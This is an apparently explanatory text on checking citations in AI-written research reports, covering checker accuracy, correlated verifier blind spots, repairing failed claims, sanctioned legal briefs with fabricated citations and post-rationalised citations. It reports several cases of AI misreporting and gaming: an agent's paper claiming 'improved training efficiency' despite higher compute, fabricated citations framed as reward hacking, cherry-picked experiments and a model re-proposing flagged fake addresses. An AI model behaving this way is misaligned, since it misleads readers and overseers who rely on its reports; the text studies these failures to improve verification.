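Wrong labels can make a checker's score too high or too low. If a checker agrees with a share *s* of the labels and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, its true accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts is between *s* − *e* and *s* + *e*. The specialists' final error rate on the known-answer claims was 9.1 per cent. If the same share of labels is wrong, a checker that scores 87.2 per cent could be right anywhere from 78 to 96 per cent of the time. The true figure would be about 95 per cent if the checker's mistakes were unrelated to the specialists', but closer to 78 if it accepted the same plausible falsehoods as they did.

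When labels are doubtful, researchers often re-examine the claims where the checker and the label disagree. Huang and colleagues did this on SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims, and their checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6 to 94.7 per cent. Some of the old labels were clearly poor, but this method can hardly lower a score, because nobody re-examines the wrong labels that the checker agreed with.

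Another approach is to test a checker only on claims where the human judges agree. To validate GANDR's claim checker, Qian and colleagues had two law-trained collaborators label 148 claims, then used only the 131 (88.5 per cent) on which they agreed as the ground truth. Claims that the two labelled differently are probably hard for software too, so leaving them out makes a checker look more accurate than it would on a full report.

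Agreement between software and people varies widely between studies. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests Chinese legal research reports, gives a kappa of 0.82 between a model's labels and an expert's. Agreement was lower between the software in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* and the students who tested its hand-over method. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two models looked for biomedical citations that pointed to the wrong paper. Kappa was 0.755 between the models but only 0.29 and 0.51 between each model and a human reader, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that a person would agree. The low figures don't show that the models were wrong, because the reader wasn't a clinician, saw only titles and abstracts, and judged a sample of 50 that deliberately included many disputed citations.

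A checker that is accurate on one set of citations may be less accurate on another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) found that its automatic existence check matched blind human labels on only 46 per cent of a hand-checked sample, partly because the check couldn't tell an invented work from a real one missing from its databases. The study used a model with web search to review the nearly 32,000 citations that the check had not confirmed, but accepted the confirmed ones without review. That shortcut had passed validation on earlier data but failed on this collection.

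### More roles or a larger model

If one model's verdict isn't good enough, a developer can use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues compared these options on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. They gave every procedure the same passages for each claim, some relevant and some written for other claims, and no procedure could search for more.

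In the procedure with roles, called a Tribunal, two models propose quotations. These go through the quotation check, and then a separate model audits them. If no quotation passes the audit, the Tribunal gives no verdict. The table compares the main options, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Verdicts for or against the claim | Share of those verdicts that were correct (%) |
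|---|---|---|---|
| One 9-billion model | 186 | 203 | 75 |
| One 27-billion model | 156 | 146 | 81 |
| Five readings by the 9-billion model, majority vote | 196 | 212 | 77 |
| Tribunal of 9-billion models | 164 | 166 | 78 |

The larger model did worse overall because it answered "not enough information" much more often. One claim was that two named men had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger one answered "not enough information". Someone checking a report might well prefer the stricter reading. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt on the smaller model and switched off step-by-step reasoning for all the models, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

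Letting the Tribunal override the 9-billion-parameter model whenever the Tribunal returned a verdict gave 195 correct answers, almost the same as the vote and at a similar cost. These gains are small, given that changing the order of the passages altered whether the answer was correct for 8 per cent of claims. In each version tested, the Tribunal also replaced six to eight correct verdicts with wrong ones.

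The choice of auditor affected the outcome more than the choice of models for the other roles. Two Tribunals of Qwen models with the same auditor reached the same outcome on at least 85 per cent of claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. When they had the same proposers but auditors of different sizes, they agreed on 72 to 75 per cent. A larger auditor did not make the verdicts more reliable.

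When the researchers removed the relevant passages, the procedures they tested still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 per cent of the claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story gave the story's source as a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this passage as evidence against the claim, software confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the smaller auditor accepted it, so the claim was marked as refuted.

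### When writer and checker share a model

Developers often use the same model to write a report and to check it. This is convenient, but the check can miss the same errors the model made when writing. In the report with 20 bad claims, 4 pass the first check. If a second check made its mistakes independently, it would catch 80 per cent of those 4 and leave about one. But if the model misses those 4 every time, more checks won't catch them, and each extra check can add false flags.

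*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let α be the chance that the checker accepts a particular error. The error survives *k* checks with probability α<sup>*k*</sup>, and the share of all errors that survive is the average of α<sup>*k*</sup> over the writer's errors. If α is 0.2 for every error, one check leaves 20 per cent of them and three checks leave 0.8 per cent. If α is 1 for a fifth of the errors and 0 for the rest, one check also leaves 20 per cent, but further checks remove none of those.

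There is some evidence of such blind spots, mostly from mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in solutions by the two other models tested. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how probable each word of another model's text was to the checking model. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the text was more probable. A model's own writing is likely to score highly on this measure, but so is any predictable text, and the study can't fully separate the two.

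To test whether a model is more lenient toward its own work, researchers have to compare how often it accepts its own errors with how often it accepts other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, has every model check its own and every other model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. It then looks only at the wrong answers and estimates whether a model accepts its own more often, after adjusting for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each writer is. A similar test for cited reports would need wrong claims from several agents, with each agent's model checking all of them.

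Switching to another company's model, the usual remedy, may not help much. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's similarly sized Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of the two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding more judges has the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

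Most accuracy figures for checkers come from tests on deliberately planted errors. Liu and colleagues had a Qwen model reword quotations and holdings, and Huang and colleagues altered sentences by hand. A checker may catch these more easily than the mistakes its own model makes when writing, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring a checker's blind spots on the writer's own errors. Collecting those errors takes work. In the report where 4 of the 76 passed claims are bad, a person would have to check about 19 to find one.

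## What to do with a claim that fails the check

When a checker flags a claim, the agent or the person running it must decide what to do with the sentence. Suppose a checker rejects the claim that household water use in Tarnwick fell by 18 per cent in the two years after the town installed smart meters. Page 37 of the annual report gives a fall from 150 to 123 litres a day, but only for homes that had not changed hands.

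Somebody should read the cited passage before changing anything, because checkers also flag good claims. When a report has few bad claims, most flags can be wrong, and an agent that deleted every flagged sentence would then delete mostly true ones. Sometimes the claim is fine and only needs a longer quotation, as was often the case with Claude Opus 5 in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues.

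In Tarnwick's case the flag is right, since the sentence covers all households and the passage doesn't.

### Five options for one claim

| Option | What happens to the Tarnwick sentence | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Find a better source | The utility's statistics for all homes give a fall from 152 to 131 litres, so the sentence now has 14 per cent and a new link | The claim matters and better evidence probably exists |
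| Narrow the claim | "In Tarnwick homes that had not changed hands, average use fell from 150 to 123 litres a day" | The passage is sound but the sentence goes beyond it |
| Delete it | The sentence goes, with anything that relied on it | The report doesn't need the claim |
| Publish it with a mark | The sentence stays, with a note that the source covers only some homes | Readers need the claim and no source settles it |
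| Withhold the report | Nobody receives the report until someone has resolved the problem | The main conclusion rests on the claim |

A new search can find evidence that the report lacked, but it is easy to misuse. An agent told to find support for the 18 per cent might try page after page until one gave that figure, and ignore the statistics for all homes. It is safer to ask for the best source on household water use in Tarnwick and rewrite the sentence from that. RARR, a method that Luyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, automatically searches the web for evidence and revises unsupported text. Rao and colleagues point out that it assumes the evidence exists. The search therefore needs a limit, after which the agent tries something else.

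Narrowing the claim takes less work, because the passage is already at hand. The phrase about smart meters must also be cut unless it gets its own link. But the narrower claim may not be enough to support the report's argument. If the report recommends meters to neighbouring Ellerby, the council needs to know the saving across all homes.

Deleting a claim can remove the basis for other claims in the report. Suppose a later paragraph multiplies Ellerby's water use by 18 per cent to estimate what the town would save. If the sentence that gave the 18 per cent figure is deleted, that estimate has no visible basis. A graph of the kind that Rasheed and colleagues propose would let software find the dependent claims, which a person otherwise has to look for. Deletion can also make a report one-sided. If the only independent figure is behind a paywall and fails the check for that reason, removing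 it leaves the meter manufacturer's figure unchallenged.

If a failed claim stays in the report with a mark, the mark should show what failed. "Unverified" could mean that a page timed out or that the source contradicts the claim, and a reader would want to treat those cases differently. A claim that its source contradicts needs correcting even if it is marked.

Withholding also makes sense when a checker finds many real errors, because it has probably missed others. If it catches a share *r* of bad claims and people have confirmed *k* of its flags, the expected number it missed is

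*k*(1 − *r*) / *r*

With *r* at 0.8, sixteen confirmed errors suggest about four more among the claims that passed.

Withholding a draft causes some delay, but correcting a report after people have acted on it takes up their time as well. In *Williams v. Honl USA* (2026), an Oregon appeal, one side's brief contained fabricated quotations and propositions of law. The court refused to accept an amended brief because it seemed to be substantially rewritten and the other side, which had already answered the original, would have had to answer again. The court also struck the original.

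### Letting an agent repair its own links

In April 2026 Rao and colleagues tested whether models could fix their own broken links. They gave three models 435 of their expert-written questions and access to urlhealth, their program for testing web addresses. The models could test the addresses they planned to cite, replace those that failed, and test again. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this while searching and writing. Google's programming interface didn't allow search and urlhealth to be used together, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the addresses in a separate turn.

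| Model | Not resolving before (%) | Not resolving after (%) | Unknown after (%) | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 19.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 | 4.1 |

The improvement is large, though its exact size is uncertain. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of the addresses, and these don't count as failures. The paper's breakdown also disagrees with its headline rates. For GPT-5.1, the breakdown lists 0.6 per cent as stale and 1.8 per cent as probably fabricated, which adds up to 2.4 per cent, while the headline rate is 0.6 per cent.

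The models may also have cited fewer pages. GPT-5.1 had 46 addresses per question in the main dataset, which took them from the search data, but it proposed 11 in the repair experiment. If the starting rate of 16.0 per cent covers everything the search returned, part of the fall comes from leaving pages out.

In preliminary runs by Rao and colleagues, a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called urlhealth but didn't act on the results. It kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 48 probably fabricated ones survived, some through as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5 per cent of the addresses were not live. A developer could prevent this with ordinary software that records rejected addresses and blocks them.

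Rao and colleagues measured whether addresses worked, but a model can supply working addresses that don't support any of its claims. If the link to Tarnwick's annual report is stale, an agent could replace it with the utility's home page, which urlhealth would class as live. That would make the agent's report harder to check, because a reader who clicks a dead link notices the problem but would have to search the utility's website to find out that the home page was no help.

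How to repair a link depends on why it failed. If the address is stale, the agent can link to the snapshot it saved or to an archived copy, so that readers see the page it used. If the address was invented, nobody knows what the claim is based on, so the agent has to search for a source from scratch.

### Corrections that kept the false statements

Lawyers have made similarly superficial repairs by hand. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers over an Oregon winery, for $12 million according to the ABA Journal. Between January and May 2025, her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed fabricated quotations to eight real sources.

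*Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an account of the court's orders by the legal data company Vaquill AI, reports that the defendants' lawyers identified two of the invented cases on 4 April. Three weeks later, the plaintiffs filed a notice of errata that neither explained nor amended the passages relying on those cases. The next brief, filed a week after that, cited six more invented cases.

The defendants asked for sanctions, and on 26 May the plaintiffs filed amended briefs. These left out the invented cases and quotations but kept the statements of law they had supported, now without citations. In one fabricated passage, attributed to a standard summary of contract law, the plaintiffs removed only the quotation marks. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke wrote, "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup." He struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. Brigandi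 and the local lawyer have to pay $110,204.38 between them, mostly towards the defendants' legal fees. The case is now on appeal, and Brigandi denies having used AI.

The amended briefs were harder to check than the originals because they stated the law without citations. A reader could catch an invented citation in the originals by looking it up once.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants' lawyers pointed out on 27 January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) writes in her order of 1 July that counsel "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

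The corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil, a real case from 2002, for example, for the principle that fiduciaries, people legally bound to act for someone else, almost always have financial interests aligned with those of the people they serve. Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. Rollo had assured the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Will ordered him to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction.

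*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the final ruling came on 13 November. Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500. The court did not sanction the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained its staff. Brinsa adds that a junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations in the original brief, and that Rollo then filed it without rechecking them.

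### Why the claim needs a new check

Both corrections changed how the citations looked without testing what remained. Support is a relation between a claim and its sources, so a verdict applies only to the pair that the checker tested. In the notation used for citation recall, a failed claim *c* with sources *R* has *f*(*c*, *R*) = 0. A repair then produces a new pair:

- A new source gives *f*(*c*, *R*′), which nobody has tested yet.
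- A narrower claim gives *f*(*c*′, *R*), which nobody has tested either.
- Removing the citation gives *f*(*c*, ∅), which is 0 for any claim that needs a source.

After every repair, the claim and its citation need rechecking, as do any other claims that depended on the old wording. One repair is to remove the citation, as in the amended briefs in Couvrette. Another is to remove the quotation marks, as in Leiske, which changes the claim from "the court wrote these words" to "the court held something like this". The new claim can also be false, as it was for Perconti.

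The Oregon Court of Appeals takes a similar view. Its *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* treats a proposition of law as fabricated if it is not reasonably related to the source cited for it, even if the source is real. According to Vaquill AI, the court allowed a lawyer in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* to file a redacted brief only if the lawyer also corrected the description of the five remaining cases.

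Any new citations also need to be checked to confirm that they exist. In a New York case, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered a lawyer to explain the false citations in a brief, and his response contained another false citation.

An agent should also record what it changed, for people who have read the earlier version. The Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal describes an errata filing that never identified the erroneous citations it was meant to correct. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in Lnu v. Blanche that a lawyer who replaces an invented case with a real one must also disclose that the first was a hallucination. Disclosure can also help the person making the correction. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) mentions an Oregon law firm that promptly acknowledged two invented citations and took remedial steps that satisfied the court.

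### Do readers open the citations?

Readers could catch a bad repair by opening the citation, but few seem to do so. The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to search pages with a summary. People reading a research report may click more often, because they have more reason to check than someone looking up a film's running time.

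Professionals also skip checks. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 87 per cent of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42 per cent copy bibliographic entries without checking them. If both figures cover the same people, at least 29 per cent gave both answers. Among peer reviewers, 77 per cent did not check references thoroughly.

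In Nuvola v. Wright, a Minnesota case quoted in *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties* (Thiele, 2026), a lawyer admitted he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited, some of which did not exist. The judge did not sanction him but reminded both sides that responding to an argument includes "a basic cite-check".

An irrelevant citation may also make people trust an answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) showed participants a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. Replacing a dead link with an irrelevant live page could therefore make a claim more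 convincing without making it better supported.

Readers' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether citations support a report's claims. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines, all since replaced or updated. Rao and colleagues report that the citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, but people rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

### Showing the passage beside the claim

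With an ordinary link, a reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage, and judge whether it supports the claim. If the report shows the passage beside the claim, the reader only has to do the last step. This also helps the many readers who would never have clicked the link.

The few measurements suggest that provenance links save time, though sometimes only modestly. *Attribute First, then Generate*, the method that chooses passages before writing, produced shorter citations than the systems it was compared with, and human assessors needed significantly less time to verify facts. Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen, which links each figure in a text to the cell of the data table it came from, and found that people verified the text about 20 per cent faster. Finding a number in a table is quick anyway, so the saving could be much larger when the source is a sentence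 in a 140-page annual report.

Saving readers time is useful only if they see enough of the passage to judge the claim. The quotation stored for the Tarnwick claim omits the start of the original sentence, which limits the fall to homes that had not changed hands. An interface that showed only the stored quotation would help readers approve the false claim faster.

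## What a passed check does not show

Even if every link in the repaired Tarnwick report works and every cited passage supports its claim, the report could still mislead Ellerby's council, because these checks only compare claims with their cited sources. They don't test whether the sources are right or whether the agent left anything out.

### Sources that are wrong or out of date

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Futurism reported that within weeks Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal,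 which later retracted their paper.

While the preprints about the invented disease were online, a citation to them would have passed every check, because they existed, their links opened and their text described the disease. A checker that reads only the matching passage would probably miss the falsehood. A person reading the whole study might well have noticed it, since Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls it "painfully obvious".

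*Cureus* also retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare in September 2026. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), 25 of the 35 studies in the review matched no identifiable publication, and the review's tables labelled them "[Placeholder]". Anyone who had cited the review for the findings of 35 studies could have pointed to a real article and a passage in it that supported the claim.

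The best remedy is a second source that reached the same result independently, preferably from the original data. Finding one takes time, so it makes sense to start with the claims that the report's conclusions depend on.

A source can also be retracted after the agent has cited it. In November 2026 the publisher Wiley retracted a 2021 article on using machine learning to predict depression among IT professionals, citing signs of systematic manipulation of the publication process (*RETRACTION* (2026)). A report written in October could have cited the article and passed the check. Checking the report later against a snapshot saved in October would miss the retraction, because the snapshot predates the notice.

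A citation to a court decision can also pass a check after the decision has been overruled. A report could state that American courts defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and cite Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984). The case is real and supports the claim, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Lawyers guard against this with citators, databases such as Shepard's and KeyCite that list later decisions and flag overruled cases. For papers, Crossref records retractions. Software can look up whether a case has been overruled or a paper retracted, and should do so again whenever somebody reuses the report.

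### Pages written by AI

AI wrote some of the pages that agents cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, Pangram classed about 16 per cent as AI-written. It had flagged none of 200 older human texts, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23 per cent.

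Druck and Smith (2026), of the marketing firm Graphite, found in *RAG Collapse* that AI-generated pages made up 38.9 per cent of ChatGPT's references in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos had found only 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT, although their total included pages they couldn't read. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, which marketers have a reason to write about. For their other questions, the share in June was 27.5 per cent. Druck and Smith also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-generated. The share therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and neither study gives a general rate for report agents.

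AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, but the AI that wrote a page may have had no better sources than the agent citing it. In tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia, nine times in answering more than a dozen questions, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. An agent can use such a page to find the document behind a statement and cite that document instead. This is better than rejecting every page that a detector flags, which would discard accurate pages and still miss many AI-written ones.

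### Several citations with one origin

Suppose the Tarnwick report cites the utility, a newspaper and a meter manufacturer for the fall in water use. If the newspaper and the manufacturer both copied the utility's figure, the reader has one piece of evidence that looks like three. The invented Twigg case gained credibility in a similar way as it moved from a blogger's article to a signed court order.

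AI makes such copies easy to produce and hard to recognise. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and had a small model write 20 new articles per question by recombining them. Once these articles made up two thirds of the pool, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten search results and received 82 to 87 per cent of the citations. Answer accuracy started at 68 per cent and ended at 68 or 70 per cent, depending on the search method, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that most citations now led to rewritten versions of the same ten pages.

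Models may also favour their own writing. In one simulation, Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 to compare things such as products, using a fixed set of web pages. They turned one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with it and asked again. Before the swap, all ten of the model's answers named the same items for 3 per cent of the questions. That share rose to 23 per cent after the swap and 88 per cent after 18 more rounds. The model cited its own articles more often than their number would predict, even after Druck and Smith adjusted for quality. This simulation assumed that a search would return the new articles. When the articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, the final figure was still 77 per cent.

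A provenance record can store where each source got the fact, so that software counts origins instead of citations. Links and shared wording help identify copies, but an AI rewrite removes the shared wording. An unusual error that appears in several sources is often a better clue. If nobody can trace the origins, the report should tell readers that its sources may not be independent.

### Evidence that the report leaves out

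A report can mislead by omission even if everything in it is true. For example, it might cite the utility's statistics, which give a 14 per cent fall in household use across Tarnwick, but leave out a council audit that gives 11 per cent.

Checks on individual citations cannot detect that a report has left out unfavourable evidence, because each verdict depends only on one claim and its sources. Suppose every citation passes in a balanced report on smart meters. If every claim unfavourable to the meters were deleted along with its citations, the verdicts on the remaining claims would not change, so citation recall and citation precision would both stay at 100 per cent. If some of the deleted claims had failed, the scores would rise.

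One-sidedness is a known weakness of research agents. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that these agents often gave one-sided answers to debate questions, as Rasheed and colleagues note. Agents that run experiments can also select among their own results, and Ding and colleagues warn that a claim may rest on a result chosen afterwards from many attempts. If an agent runs 20 experiments and reports only the one that worked, the reported number will match its log, but readers also need to know about the other 19.

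Recording contradicting passages makes some omissions visible. When the agent reads the council audit, it stores the 11 per cent passage with a "contradicts" link to the claim, even if it never cites the audit. Software can then list every recorded conflict that the report doesn't mention. Rasheed and colleagues also want the record to show how the agent resolved each conflict. For example, the agent may have set the audit aside because it covered only the first year. That may be a good reason, since a report needn't mention every weak source, but a reader can judge the reason only if the agent recorded it.

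Rasheed and colleagues illustrate this with a report on whether retrieving documents makes a model's long answers more accurate. The graph reveals a source that contradicts the report's claim that the benefit holds for models of all sizes. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often a working agent would notice such a conflict.

An agent also can't record evidence it never found. A search for "smart meters save water" might not return the audit. The best available remedy is probably to have an agent or person who hasn't seen the draft search for evidence against the main conclusions. This search can find omissions but can't prove that none remain.

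### Conclusions that no passage contains

Research reports are supposed to combine sources, and the result often appears in none of them. Suppose the Tarnwick report argues as follows:

1. Tarnwick installed smart meters, and household water use fell by 14 per cent over the next two years.
2. Ellerby has similar households and no smart meters.
3. Smart meters would therefore cut household water use in Ellerby by 14 per cent.

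The sources fully support both premises but not the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if the meters caused the whole fall in Tarnwick and would work equally well in Ellerby. Water use in Ellerby might also have fallen by 10 per cent in those two years, without meters, because both towns had wet summers. If so, and if Tarnwick would have followed the same trend without meters, its meters account for only about 4 of the 14 percentage points.

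When a report draws an unsound conclusion from two sources, a checker that searches each source for the conclusion will reject it, but will also reject a sound conclusion that neither source states. A checker that reads both sources together may accept the unsound conclusion unless it detects the missing assumptions. A record of the inference would state those assumptions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
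| Premises | The fall in Tarnwick; the similarity of the two towns |
| Type of step | Induction from one town |
| Assumptions | Nothing else reduced water use in Tarnwick; households in Ellerby would respond in the same way |
| Evidence for the assumptions | None recorded |
| Conclusion | Smart meters would cut household use in Ellerby by 14 per cent |

Each assumption is now a claim someone can check. To check the first, an agent would ask what happened in towns without meters, which would lead it to Ellerby's own figures. Until someone does this, the report should say only that use fell after Tarnwick installed meters.

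Rasheed and colleagues describe a similar gap. The AI Scientist, an agent from the company Sakana, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but needed 23 per cent more computing operations and 18 per cent more time. The agent's paper nevertheless claimed "improved training efficiency", with accuracy as the main evidence. Checking the accuracy figures against the log would not have exposed the problem. A record that put the original goal next to the conclusion would have made it much easier to spot. Scientists also confirmed Kosmos's interpretive statements less often than its other types of statement.

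The model usually writes this record itself, though, and may supply a tidy justification for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

### Citations attached after the claim

Models can settle on a claim from memory and then find a document to cite for it. Jonas Wallat, Maria Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement.

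Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite retrieved documents. The model answered a question from five documents. The researchers then added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. They took a citation of the altered document for that phrase as a sign of post-rationalisation. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12 per cent of cases when that document was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

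Khan and Bhuyan, who ran the Joker experiment, added a control in September 2026 that measured how often a model cites the same document without the added words. If any citation counts, this rate is 100 per cent for a document that the answer already cites elsewhere, so a high rate after adding the words would not show that they had an effect. Khan and Bhuyan therefore counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. When the words were added to a previously uncited document, the small open model they tested cited it for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

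These rates are far below 57 per cent, but the models and citation rules differed. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, whereas Command R+ could cite both the altered document and the original. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than that model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. However, the agents had to use fixed passages instead of searching, and the test could easily have missed a change of less than about 7 points.

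Neither experiment proves that an answer came from memory. A citation that moves shows that the model's choice of source depends on surface wording. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may also have moved the citation because it was following its instructions to use the passages, one of which now contained the words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, simple questions such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. An important early signal was that the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors. Amplifying the parts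 that promote citing by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. In this model, then, deciding to cite seems to be partly separate from producing the answer, though larger models and longer reports may work differently.

Whether an agent read a source before or after writing a claim matters little to a reader who has opened the source and has good reason to trust it. If the annual report supports the claim about water use, the claim is equally well founded in either case. Scholars also write from memory and look up the reference later.

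It matters more when the agent could choose among many pages. Suppose a claim is false, and each page on the subject has an independent 5 per cent chance of repeating it. An agent that searches through *n* pages for support will find some with probability

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

If each page independently has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to support a false claim, an agent that reads 20 pages has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The cited passage will support the claim whether the agent read one page or 20, but it is much weaker evidence if the agent kept looking until it found support. In that case the agent has probably passed over pages that gave a different answer, and the reader sees only the final citation.

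A passed check does not show whether the agent wrote a claim from the cited source or wrote it from memory and found the source afterwards. The difference matters to readers who rely on unchecked claims, which may be most of the claims in a long report. Good results on a sample are a reason to trust the rest if the agent writes from its sources, but a weaker reason if it writes from memory, because its memory may be good on the sampled topics and out of date on others. An organisation that corrects a document also expects the agent's answers to change, and they may not if the agent writes from memory.

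Choosing passages before writing makes such citations less likely. A developer can test whether this has worked by changing a figure in a stored passage, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test in training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the added words.
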